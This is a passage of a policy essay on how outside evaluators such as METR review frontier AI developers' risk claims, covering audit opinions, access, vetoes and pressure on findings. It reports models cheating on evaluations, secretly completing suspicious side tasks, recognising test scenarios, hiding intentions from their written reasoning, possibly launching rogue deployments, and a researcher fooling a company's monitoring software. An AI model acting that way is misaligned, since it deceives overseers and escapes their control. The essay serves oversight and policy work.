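
| Job | What the evaluator does | What the evaluator can conclude | What this job alone leaves open |
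|---|---|---|---|
| Run tests | Tries to get the model to do something | "The model did this in our tests" | Whether the developer's view of the risk is right |
| Check the developer's tests | Examines the methods, data and marking | "These scores are reliable", or not | Whether low scores make the model safe |
| Review the argument | Asks whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion | "The evidence supports the conclusion", or not | Whether there is important evidence the reviewer never saw |
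| Certify | Compares the model or the company with an agreed standard | "The developer meets the standard" | Anything the standard omits |

AISI ran tests to measure how far Mythos Preview got through a simulated attack. In 2025, METR did something closer to checking a developer's tests when it gave OpenAI recommendations on the company's experiments with gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download. METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments about risk.

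Certification is the hardest job because nobody has agreed on a standard for how safe a frontier model must be. An evaluator can still judge whether a developer has crossed one of its own thresholds. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in November 2026 that it looked as if Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. She presented this as her own impression from reading a METR report and the policy. An official who wrote that "METR has determined that Anthropic crossed its threshold" would be presenting one employee's impression as something close to a certification.

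METR has been careful to distinguish informal pilots from formal third-party evaluation. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an older statement in which METR described its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots and said it did not yet have formal arrangements to act as a third-party evaluator.

### METR's 2025 pilot review

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how an outsider can agree with a developer without endorsing everything the developer wrote. Bowman and colleagues argued in Anthropic's 2025 pilot report that the risk of sabotage by the company's deployed models was very low, but not fully negligible. METR spent about ten weeks examining that argument for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

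Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review and some of the evidence behind both. METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions that METR's conclusion would depend on. For example, it asked Anthropic to confirm that nobody had trained the model to silently hide an ability, and that METR's access was good enough to get roughly the best performance Anthropic had seen.

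In response to one of these questions, Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that gets lower rewards for writing down a bad intention may learn to leave the intention out. When METR asked for more detail, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An evaluator who only tested the finished model would probably have missed the problem.

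METR then wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. It wrote that it "did not notice substantial inconsistencies" between that person's account and the checklist. One interview is weak evidence that the answers were right, but METR gave the number, so readers can decide how much weight to give the interview.

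For each major claim, METR separately rated whether Anthropic had supplied enough information, whether its reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. METR could therefore agree with the central claim while recording problems with both the information and the reasoning.

METR was less careful with the wording of its overall conclusion. In the executive summary, it agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "low", but later it agreed that the risk from internal use of Opus 4 was "very low". Anthropic had claimed that the risk was "very low" for both internal and external use. The difference may be accidental, but Anthropic has since changed a rating from "very low" to "low" to indicate that a risk had risen. A reviewer should repeat the claim exactly, including its scope, and then say whether it agrees.

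### The sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6

In March 2026, METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* for a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, this time using Anthropic's own words to call the risk "very low but not negligible". But it had stronger reservations about Anthropic's argument.

Anthropic relied on four general claims. METR agreed with two of them and mostly agreed with a third, that Anthropic's training was unlikely to give a model consistent dangerous goals. METR was uncertain about the fourth, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from Anthropic's tests. It expected the model to recognise that many of the test scenarios were artificial, and thought readers could learn little from the results unless Anthropic investigated how often this happened and how it changed the model's behaviour.

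METR also listed misbehaviour that made it suspect there was more to find. While measuring time horizons, it had found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. It warned that it had used different infrastructure and methods of detecting cheating for the two models, so the comparison is rough.

METR could doubt such an important claim and still accept the conclusion partly because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new demonstration of its abilities. METR wrote that it would have been less confident without this evidence. The evidence was reasonable to use, but it came from outside Anthropic's report, and METR had to point this out so that readers would not attribute all of METR's confidence to Anthropic's argument.

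Some of METR's judgements depended on private messages. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at secretly completing a suspicious side task when told to do so. It later told METR that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. Readers can't examine the problems, but they learn that private evidence changed METR's opinion and in which direction.

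### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the evidence

In May 2026, METR reviewed another Anthropic argument, the section on automated research in the February Risk Report. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this.

Anthropic claimed that neither Opus 4.6 nor any less capable Anthropic model was likely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It argued that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and so could not fully automate AI research. It treated ability in AI research as an early sign of ability in other fields. Opus 4.6 had done too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to be useful, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

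Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, but five had initially given answers that suggested a higher risk. Three thought it likely that the model could do the job within three months, given better tools, and two thought this was already possible. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

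Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered "no". Anthropic had counted this person as a "no" because it thought they "clearly" had a different question in mind. METR corrected the count to fifteen participants who put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one who did not directly answer.

METR had missed this in March, when it wrote that all five had changed their answers to negative ones. It did not yet have a detailed account of the follow-up. A reviewer who repeats a developer's figure should therefore say whether it saw the individual answers or only the developer's summary.

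The survey's lowest probability option was a bigger problem than the missing answer. It was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so fifteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would have ticked the same box as fifteen who thought it was 1%. A survey with that option can't support the statement that a risk is "very low", however many people answer it. METR recommended adding an option below 1% or letting people write any percentage.

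METR had further objections to the way Anthropic ran the survey:

- Its title and opening lines told employees that Anthropic would use the answers to decide whether the model had reached a higher safety level.
- One table asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months, which could encourage people to give low estimates.
- Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.
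- METR's own earlier research suggested that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them work.

Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because a model could speed up research dangerously without fully automating it, for example by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. METR also wanted an explicit argument that AI research is a good early sign for other fields. It thought this claim was probably right but had not investigated it deeply, because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

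METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of its own evaluations and because nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating any important field of research, although the model had been public for months.

The lack of reports is fairly good evidence against the automation of a whole field of science, because many people had access to the model and anyone who achieved this would find it hard to keep the results secret. It is much weaker evidence against quieter harms, such as a company speeding up its own secret research by half. METR also noted that this evidence appeared after the model's release, so nobody could have relied on it when making the release decision. A regulator who wants to know whether Anthropic's February decision was well founded should look at METR's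 criticism of the evidence rather than its agreement with the rating.

METR's labels partly hide that criticism. It reserves "critical" for problems that make it significantly disagree with the developer's main conclusion. In May it used the milder "significant" throughout, but said it would have called some problems "critical" if it hadn't had the outside evidence. A developer with almost no evidence could therefore avoid the worst label if METR agreed with its conclusion for other reasons. The labels would be clearer if METR first rated how well the developer's evidence alone supports the claim.

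METR also renamed the middle label from "non-critical" in 2025 to "significant issue(s)" in 2026, with a similar definition. An official comparing the two years could easily think that Anthropic's reasoning had become worse, when part of the difference is the new name.

### The four opinions of financial auditors

Financial auditors avoid some of this ambiguity by choosing among four standard opinions on a company's accounts. The choice depends on whether there is an error or a lack of evidence, whether the problem is material (large enough to affect the decisions of people who use the accounts), and whether it is pervasive (affecting much more than an isolated part of the accounts).

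Suppose an AI developer claims: "With up to 100 million tokens per attempt, our model takes over the simulated corporate network in fewer than 1% of attempts." An outside evaluator could adapt the four opinions like this:

| Opinion | When a financial auditor gives it | What the AI evaluator could write |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The auditor has enough evidence and finds no material error | "In our opinion, the claim is correct. We ran 400 independent attempts on the released version with its refusals removed, and none succeeded." |
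| Qualified | A material error or gap in the evidence affects a limited part of the accounts | "In our opinion, the claim is correct except as it applies to business customers. They can give the model security tools that we were not allowed to test." |
| Adverse | Errors are both material and pervasive | "In our opinion, the claim is wrong. The model succeeded in 22 of 400 attempts, or 5.5%." |
| Disclaimer | The auditor could not get enough evidence, and the possible errors could be both material and pervasive | "We express no opinion. We saw the developer's summary of the scores, but could not run the model or read its outputs." |

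The unqualified opinion is justified because 400 independent failures put the 95% upper bound on the model's success rate at about 0.7%, below the 1% in the claim. With only 20 failures, the upper bound would be far above 1%, and the evaluator would have to write a disclaimer even though the model had never succeeded.

A disclaimer is easy to misread as mild approval. "The evaluator did not identify any problems" might reassure an official even if the evaluator was unable to look for them. "We express no opinion" is harder to misread. It also doesn't accuse the developer, whose claim may be true.

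In May, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but found fault with how Anthropic had reached it. None of the four opinions quite matches that judgement, but US audits of larger listed companies offer a closer comparison, because the auditor also gives an opinion on internal controls over financial reporting. A company can get an unqualified opinion on its accounts and an adverse opinion on its controls in the same year if the auditor does enough extra work to confirm the numbers. Two headings, one for the claim and one for the developer's evidence, would let an official see both of METR's judgements at once.

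AI evaluators can't copy the whole system. Financial auditors compare accounts with detailed accounting standards and have decades of practice in deciding what counts as material. In the example above, nobody has settled whether a true success rate of 1.2% would be a material error. The evaluator and the regulator would have to decide this before the test, or the developer could argue afterwards that the difference was trivial. An unqualified opinion would also cover only the score on the simulated network. It would not mean that the model is safe, just as approving a company's accounts is not a recommendation to buy its shares.

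### How METR discloses its access and its limits

METR adds an appendix to each review explaining how it worked with Anthropic. These details help readers judge how independent the conclusion is.

| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 or less capable Anthropic models |
| Main private evidence | Unredacted report, checklist answers, one interview | Unredacted report, answers to more than two dozen questions | Survey questions, summaries of the follow-ups, signs of faster research |
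| Anthropic's control over METR's text | Review before publication, which METR understood as a check for confidential information | Redactions and a general veto | Redactions and a general veto |
| Changes Anthropic required | None | METR reworded one minor issue | None |
| Problems removed between drafts | From 6 significant and 17 minor to 3 and 9 | 2 significant and 6 minor | 1 significant and 1 minor |

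The veto could create something like the publication bias seen in medicine. If a developer can block an unfavourable review, readers who see three favourable ones can't tell whether it blocked a fourth. Anthropic reduced this risk in 2026 by letting METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way. If the review had never appeared, people could have asked why. METR wants to limit future publication checks to redactions.

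METR also assessed Anthropic's redactions of its own report. There were five in March, and METR thought each was justified on balance and that none had a large influence on its conclusions. But it suggested a more accurate label for one and said that Anthropic could have published part of another with little downside. This detail is more useful than "we reviewed the redactions" because readers most need to know whether the hidden text would change the conclusion.

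When a developer fixes some of the problems a reviewer found in a draft, a review of the fixed version can also mislead readers by making the original look better than it was. In 2026, METR therefore published two versions of each review and recommended the one that covers the report as originally received. After Anthropic's revisions, METR dropped several objections from its second March review, including a complaint that Anthropic had not said clearly which abilities a model would need for sabotage.

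In the original May version, METR called the miscounted survey answer a significant issue. In the updated version, also from May, it wrote that it had no issues with how Anthropic presented the evidence, because it expected Anthropic to correct the count. An official who read only the updated summary would find the mistake in a footnote and an appendix.

METR discloses its financial links in a short statement. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR does not accept compensation for this work, but that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens, which it also uses for its research. METR's *Featured Research* mentions that METR provides technical assistance to the European AI Office. Officials there should know this too, because they may receive a report from an organisation that also advises them.

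### The 2026 Frontier Risk Reports

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR made its own assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, instead of reviewing a developer's argument. Each company received a private report and approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote one public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits to improve accuracy or add information.

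This gave METR more control over the text than it had in its reviews, but less certainty that a company would stay in the pilot. Any company could leave silently before approving the use of its information, so the public might never have learned that it had taken part. A company could not veto a report it disliked, but it could have withdrawn its own evidence. METR disclosed this arrangement and said that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

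At the top of the report, METR stated in one sentence that, except where noted, the companies had not redacted any information important to its conclusions. The sentence works much like an unqualified audit opinion, although METR explained that it was a subjective judgement and that the companies had redacted some interesting supporting details.

METR could not say the same about its next assessment, published on 5 November 2026, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it considered most useful, so the public had to trust METR's judgement more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating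 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

His reason may be good, but it doesn't make the public evidence stronger. Under Article 91, the AI Office could ask Anthropic for the redacted passages. Other readers must rely on METR's account of what the evidence showed, and METR was right to say so.

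METR also worded its main estimate in a way that other evaluators could copy. It calculated that Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It then gave a rougher estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks in general: about double, with a range of 1.3 to 3. The wider range allows for the possibility that the index is a poor measure of real progress. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR reported some disagreement and uncertainty within its team, which a single agreed figure would have hidden.

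Careful wording may be lost when others report a conclusion. METR wrote that it "did not see evidence" of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* labeled this "No bottlenecks". According to Infobae, METR had warned that its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work and that it was not confident in the conclusion. An evaluator could make such a warning harder to omit by putting it in the same sentence as the conclusion: "We found no major bottleneck, but we changed our minds about this several times and may be wrong."

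### Results in someone else's document

Many evaluators never publish a full report, and the public sees their results only in the developer's system card. SecureBio's mixed results for Astra, for example, appear in OpenAI's card.

OpenAI deserves some credit for including results that point in different directions. But OpenAI wrote the card, and an official can't tell from the scores alone whether SecureBio agrees that OpenAI need not treat Astra as Critical in biology. The card supports the sentence "SecureBio measured these scores" but not "SecureBio confirmed OpenAI's assessment", which would require SecureBio to have reviewed OpenAI's argument as well.

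Corrections are also harder to follow in a summary. When OpenAI lowered Astra's score on one of SecureBio's tests, an official would have wanted to know who found the mistake and whether it affected any other result. Similarly, OpenAI's card and AISI gave different success counts for GPT-5.5, and readers could not tell whether both described the same runs.

An evaluator that publishes its own report can explain such things there. If it can't publish one, it could write a short statement and ask the developer to print it. The statement would cover which version the evaluator tested, what it could not test, whether it reviewed the developer's conclusion, and whether the developer left out any of its results. The EU Code requires signatories to pass evaluators' reports on to the AI Office, so officials there may be able to read what SecureBio wrote even when the public can't.

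*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard way to supply this context. It covers six subjects: who the auditors are, what they examined, which methods they used, what access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Staufer and colleagues examined 24 evaluation reports and found that most omitted important context, such as the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access to the model.

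METR's reviews cover most of these subjects well but give less detail about the reviewers, whom METR describes in its appendices only as a small team. This detail matters when a conclusion depends on expertise. METR's admission that it lacked the knowledge to assess biological weapons was more informative than a general assurance that "experts" had done the work.

### How much assurance the access can support

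*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests summarising the strength of an outside assessment with four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest level, AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, AAL-4, they continuously verify the company's claims with methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. The paper treats AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

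A level like this describes how thorough the audit was, not how dangerous the model is. A model could pass an AAL-1 audit and fail an AAL-3 audit because the second auditors found something the first could not have seen. An evaluator who states the level should therefore put it beside the conclusion and avoid phrases such as "AAL-2 safe".

METR's 2025 review used Anthropic's estimate of how much more computation, adjusted for better algorithms, it had used to train Opus 4 than earlier models. METR could not directly verify the estimate. A reviewer with that degree of access can write "we found nothing that contradicts the company's account", which financial reviewers call limited assurance. To write "the company's account is accurate", the reviewer would need to have checked the records.

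Access also varies by model. AISI tested Mythos Preview but reportedly did not test a later model, Mythos 5.1, before its release. An official should not read the missing result as a pass or a failure. AISI's findings about the older model don't apply to the newer one. A developer that describes its models as "tested by AISI" should say which ones.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving closer access to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Apollo Research has since begun to assess OpenAI's argument that its models will not work against the company. McCandlish pointed out that METR's November report on Anthropic came from a separate arrangement that began earlier in the year. Officials should therefore not treat that report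 as the first result of the new commitment.

That earlier arrangement still suggests what embedded evaluators might be able to say. METR worked with Anthropic's data for about eleven weeks, interviewed its researchers and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models. This access let METR discuss a speed-up that was much harder to see from public models alone. McCandlish wrote that METR had complete independence to form its conclusions, but METR was not entirely free to publish the evidence for them.

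Embedded evaluators will also see more than they can publish. They may depend on the developer's staff for daily help, and an evaluator who sits in the company's meetings could come to share its assumptions. Their reports should state how long they stayed, which systems and people they could not reach, who could change or block the text, and whether they could have announced that they were leaving. With those facts, an official can tell whether evaluators who write "we found no serious problem" were free to look for one and report it.

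## Handle the pressure for a firm conclusion

An evaluator who is free to publish can still feel pressure to write a firmer conclusion than the evidence supports, even if nobody asks for a false statement. If the results are mixed and a policy allows only "crossed" or "not crossed", the evaluator has to pick one, and one answer may be far worse for the company than the other.

### A finding that would have forced a pause

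Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to have this problem. A model that crossed a capability threshold needed stricter safeguards, and the company was supposed to hold the model back if it could not provide them. At the highest thresholds, people generally understood the policy to require Anthropic to protect its models from theft by state-backed attackers. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy's third version, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting it almost as severely.

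A finding that a model had crossed one of those thresholds could therefore have badly damaged the company. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", along with pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. He does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable calls.

His account is valuable because he worked on these decisions, but he had been pushing to change the policy for about a year, so he had a reason to stress its faults. Outsiders cannot check whether every decision was reasonable.

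A calculation shows how the consequence of a finding can affect the finding itself. Suppose a model has a dangerous capability with probability p. A precaution would prevent harm H if the model has the capability, and would impose a burden C either way. The precaution is worth taking if p × H is greater than C, or if p is greater than C/H.

If H is 100 units, safeguards that cost 5 are worthwhile above a probability of 5%, while a pause that costs 50 is worthwhile only above 50%. An author who puts the probability at 30% should support the safeguards and oppose the pause. But if "crossed" automatically triggers a pause, the author can oppose the pause only by writing "not crossed", which presents an opinion about the pause as a fact about the model. A company has even more reason to do this, because it pays the whole cost of a pause while other people would suffer most of the harm.

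Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) now separates the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever its competitors do from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. Its Risk Reports describe the level of risk, but a high rating does not automatically stop the company from going ahead with a model. If it does go ahead, it has to explain in the report how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it did to alert the public and governments. Karnofsky argues that people will find it easier to be honest in such a report.

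*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports that Anthropic's main justification for the new policy was that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead. The incentive not to declare a threshold was a further reason.

If Karnofsky is right about the incentive, Anthropic should have become more willing to publish unwelcome findings. It did raise its rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low" six months later. But by then it had more capable models and had seen several cybersecurity incidents, so it might have raised the rating under the old policy too.

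The change also weakens frank findings, which used to commit the company to act and now mostly commit it to explain itself. Karnofsky concedes that "with flexibility to do the right thing comes flexibility to do nothing". He hopes outsiders will compare companies' reports and embarrass the companies that do badly. He also believes no frontier company would have paused for long on its own. If he is right, the old commitment distorted findings without providing the protection it seemed to offer.

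A critic could accept all of this but conclude that if a company struggles to measure its models fairly when its own pause depends on the result, a regulator could keep the pause and have someone else measure the models.

### Release dates, access and officials

Even without a pause at stake, evaluators often cannot get a clear answer before a release. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. A laboratory trial could provide better evidence, but an author with a release date in three weeks has time only for the quick tests, and more powerful models are available by the time a trial ends. The trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, tested models from mid-2025 and appeared in 2026.

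A developer can sometimes delay a release because it controls the schedule. When OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards and gathered more evidence. Outside evaluators who receive a model shortly before release can only report how little time they had and limit their conclusion accordingly.

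Outside evaluators also depend on developers for access, and better access lets them write firmer conclusions. In its first Frontier Risk Report, METR concluded that AI agents at four companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company. METR says in its *Progress Report* (2026), an update for its supporters, that its access and the breadth of its analysis let it put an upper limit on the risk "without the caveats needed by previous projects".

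An evaluator therefore has two reasons to avoid annoying a developer. Without access it can say much less, and donors like to see clear results. METR has still published unwelcome findings. One of its researchers worked inside Anthropic for several weeks and disabled or fooled the company's existing monitoring software with modest effort. METR added that monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. This is good evidence that METR can criticise a company it depends on, though readers can't see criticisms that an evaluator chose to leave out of its report.

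Officials press for a firm conclusion because they have to act on it. Commissioner Virkkunen has said that companies should not market systems they call very dangerous. Her position is understandable, but it ties a consequence to a company's wording, much as Anthropic's old policy did. A developer that expects this response has a reason to describe the same test results more mildly, though her remark doesn't prove that any developer has done so.

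### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on such conflicts of interest comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required industrial plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The rules looked strict because auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

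Almost nobody trusted the reports. Plants that disclosed what they paid for an audit had paid about 24,000 rupees on average, and for most of them a genuine audit would have cost more than that. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly chose half of the plants in each of two regions for a new system with four parts:

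- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit;
- an independent agency repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal standard. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the change did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

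The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants improved the most. Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed. They found some non-experimental evidence that the payments for accuracy helped on their own.

Part of this should apply to AI, because a developer that chooses its evaluators and can end their access has similar influence. Money may matter less, at least for an evaluator such as METR that takes no payment for its risk assessments.

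Repeating a random sample of measurements would also work for test scores. The AI Office could pick one in five of the evaluations in a Model Report at random and ask someone else to rerun them. It could not check a statement such as "the residual risk is acceptable" this way, because repeating a measurement cannot show whether that is true.

There are also far fewer AI reports than pollution audits. An audit team in Gujarat could visit up to 15 plants a year. If it lied about one reading at each plant, and each reading had an independent 20% chance of being repeated, the chance of at least one repeat would be 1 − 0.8^15, or about 96%. For an AI evaluator who published three misleading scores, the chance would be only about 49%. To create the same deterrent, a regulator would need to repeat about two-thirds of the scores. Random assignment would also be difficult, since few organisations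 can test a frontier model for help with biological weapons.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The evidence on deadlines is weaker. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has agreed to review deadlines in return. By 2008, the FDA was promising to decide on 90% of new drug applications within ten months.

*Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) originally reported that 14% of the drugs the agency approved shortly before a deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of the others. A severe problem meant that the drug left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the agency's most serious kind.

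The FDA then found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings but said the agency's own records had also missed some. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. The correction reduced the ratio from almost 5:1 to 3:1. These percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a handful can change the result considerably.

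In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed Carpenter's 2012 follow-up paper, written with other colleagues. They wrote that the paper contained clear errors and ignored other obvious explanations, and that the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant" once they corrected for these. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also answered the 2008 study, so neither side was neutral about the agency's work.

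Later data give Carpenter some support. Among 222 new treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, safety problems were about 1.9 times as frequent for those it approved near a deadline (95% interval 1.2 to 3.0). But treatments with reviews shorter than 200 days had fewer problems than the rest, so speed alone doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps easy applications are quick to review and safe, while difficult ones take reviewers up to the deadline and would lead to more problems anyway. Nobody assigned the deadlines at random, so these studies cannot establish whether deadline pressure caused the problems.

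The FDA findings are a reason to look for the same pattern in AI. A developer can usually move its release date, while the FDA could not move its deadlines, but AI evaluators may have days where the agency had months. The STREAM standard already includes an item on how much time a developer allowed for interpreting its results before release. If companies reported this consistently, a regulator could check whether rushed reports need more corrections later.

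### When the pressure favours alarm

Pollution auditors and companies with a release date have reasons to reassure. Authors can also have reasons to exaggerate a danger, as the British government's September 2002 dossier on Iraq's weapons shows. The dossier drew on the work of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which assesses intelligence for ministers. After the invasion, searches failed to find the expected weapons, and an inquiry under Lord Butler examined what had gone wrong.

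When officials turned secret assessments into the public dossier, they lost the warnings about how little intelligence some judgements relied on. The Butler Review did not accuse anyone of inventing evidence, and according to excerpts in the Los Angeles Times (2004), it found that officials had made "strenuous efforts" to keep every statement in the dossier within the JIC's judgements. But it also concluded, as quoted by PBS (2004), that readers may have come away believing there was "fuller and firmer intelligence behind the judgments than was the case".

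The dossier's best-known claim was that Iraq could use some chemical and biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. It came from a vague report, and analysts thought it referred to short-range battlefield weapons, but the dossier did not mention this. Some newspapers took the claim to include ballistic missiles. The Butler Review suggested that the dossier could have both attributed the claim to a source and stated that the type of weapon and the context were unclear.

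AI results pass through similar stages. An evaluator writes a long report, the developer summarises it in a system card, and an official may repeat one sentence from the summary. Any of them could drop a caveat without intending to mislead.

The comparison has limits. AI evaluators can often publish their methods and repeat a test, while intelligence agencies have to protect their sources and may never be able to check a finding again. The pressure may also push in a different direction, because the dossier made a public case for action against a threat, while a developer usually wants permission to proceed. The caveats most likely to disappear from a Model Report are therefore probably the ones that make the model look more dangerous.

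Precautionary designations are harder to classify because a company can benefit from both alarm and reassurance when it warns that its model may be dangerous and then releases it with safeguards. This behavior has at least three plausible interpretations.

The most favourable interpretation is that the company is being careful. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after supporting a large laboratory trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If it had waited for proof, it would have gone those months without the extra protection.

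A sceptic might suspect that a company reports danger for publicity, since a dangerous model sounds like a powerful one. A company can also use alarm to promote a policy, and Anthropic writes that it hoped to use evidence from its thresholds to persuade other companies and governments to act. But the safeguards were a lot of trouble for a publicity exercise. According to Karnofsky, they needed work from many parts of the company, and the filters annoyed customers when they blocked harmless requests. He is still unsure whether the protection was worth the effort. The plan to persuade others did not work well, because the company was itself too uncertain to make a strong case.

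The designation may also be convenient, because it lets a company skip the difficult question of whether the model has the capability, as long as the safeguards are practical. Anthropic wrote that it could apply ASL-3 "at reasonable costs", and Karnofsky felt the pressure to deny capabilities at the thresholds where the safeguards weren't achievable. This pattern fits a company that is cautious only when the safeguards are practical. It also fits an honest company, since fewer models will have reached the higher thresholds. Astra is a partial counterexample, because OpenAI declared the model Critical even though that required stronger safeguards during development and before release.

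A regulator can ask the company which study might show whether the precaution is needed, who is running it, and when it will finish. A careful company should be able to answer, so a failure to answer is some evidence that the company finds the uncertainty convenient.

### Ways to stop short of a verdict

Authors find it easier to resist pressure if the rules give them something acceptable to write when the evidence is unclear.

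The most useful rule is a default that everyone agrees on before testing. If the company's policy states in advance that an inconclusive biology test leads to stronger safeguards, the author can report the result as inconclusive without arguing for a particular outcome. The default can't be too burdensome, or the pressure will return. If Anthropic's old policy had required a pause after every unclear result at the highest thresholds, the incentive to find the results clear would have been even stronger.

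A report can also include an "insufficient evidence" category, like an auditor's disclaimer. Evaluators could abuse it, because nobody can prove them wrong if they never reach a conclusion. To prevent this, a regulator could make them name the missing evidence and explain why they did not collect it. The regulator can act on a specific reason such as "we had no access to a helpful-only version," but not on "more research is needed."

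Authors should also record dissent, as OpenAI has proposed to do for its training runs. The record should show whether a panel split nine to one or five to five. Dissenters must be able to write their own reasons, since the majority may understate the opposing case.

Finally, a conclusion can have an expiry date, much as a Model Report goes out of date under the EU Code. This makes a precautionary designation less convenient for the company, which must regularly explain why it still has no firm answer.

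All of this has to survive the journey into a summary. After the Butler Review, the JIC began to put a box on the front page of each assessment, next to the key judgements, that set out the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence. Sir John Scarlett, the committee's chairman when the dossier appeared, described the box to the later Iraq Inquiry, whose report covers this in *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*. He said it let analysts state their judgements while flagging the caveats. An AI evaluator could do the same with a short box like this one, which describes an invented model:

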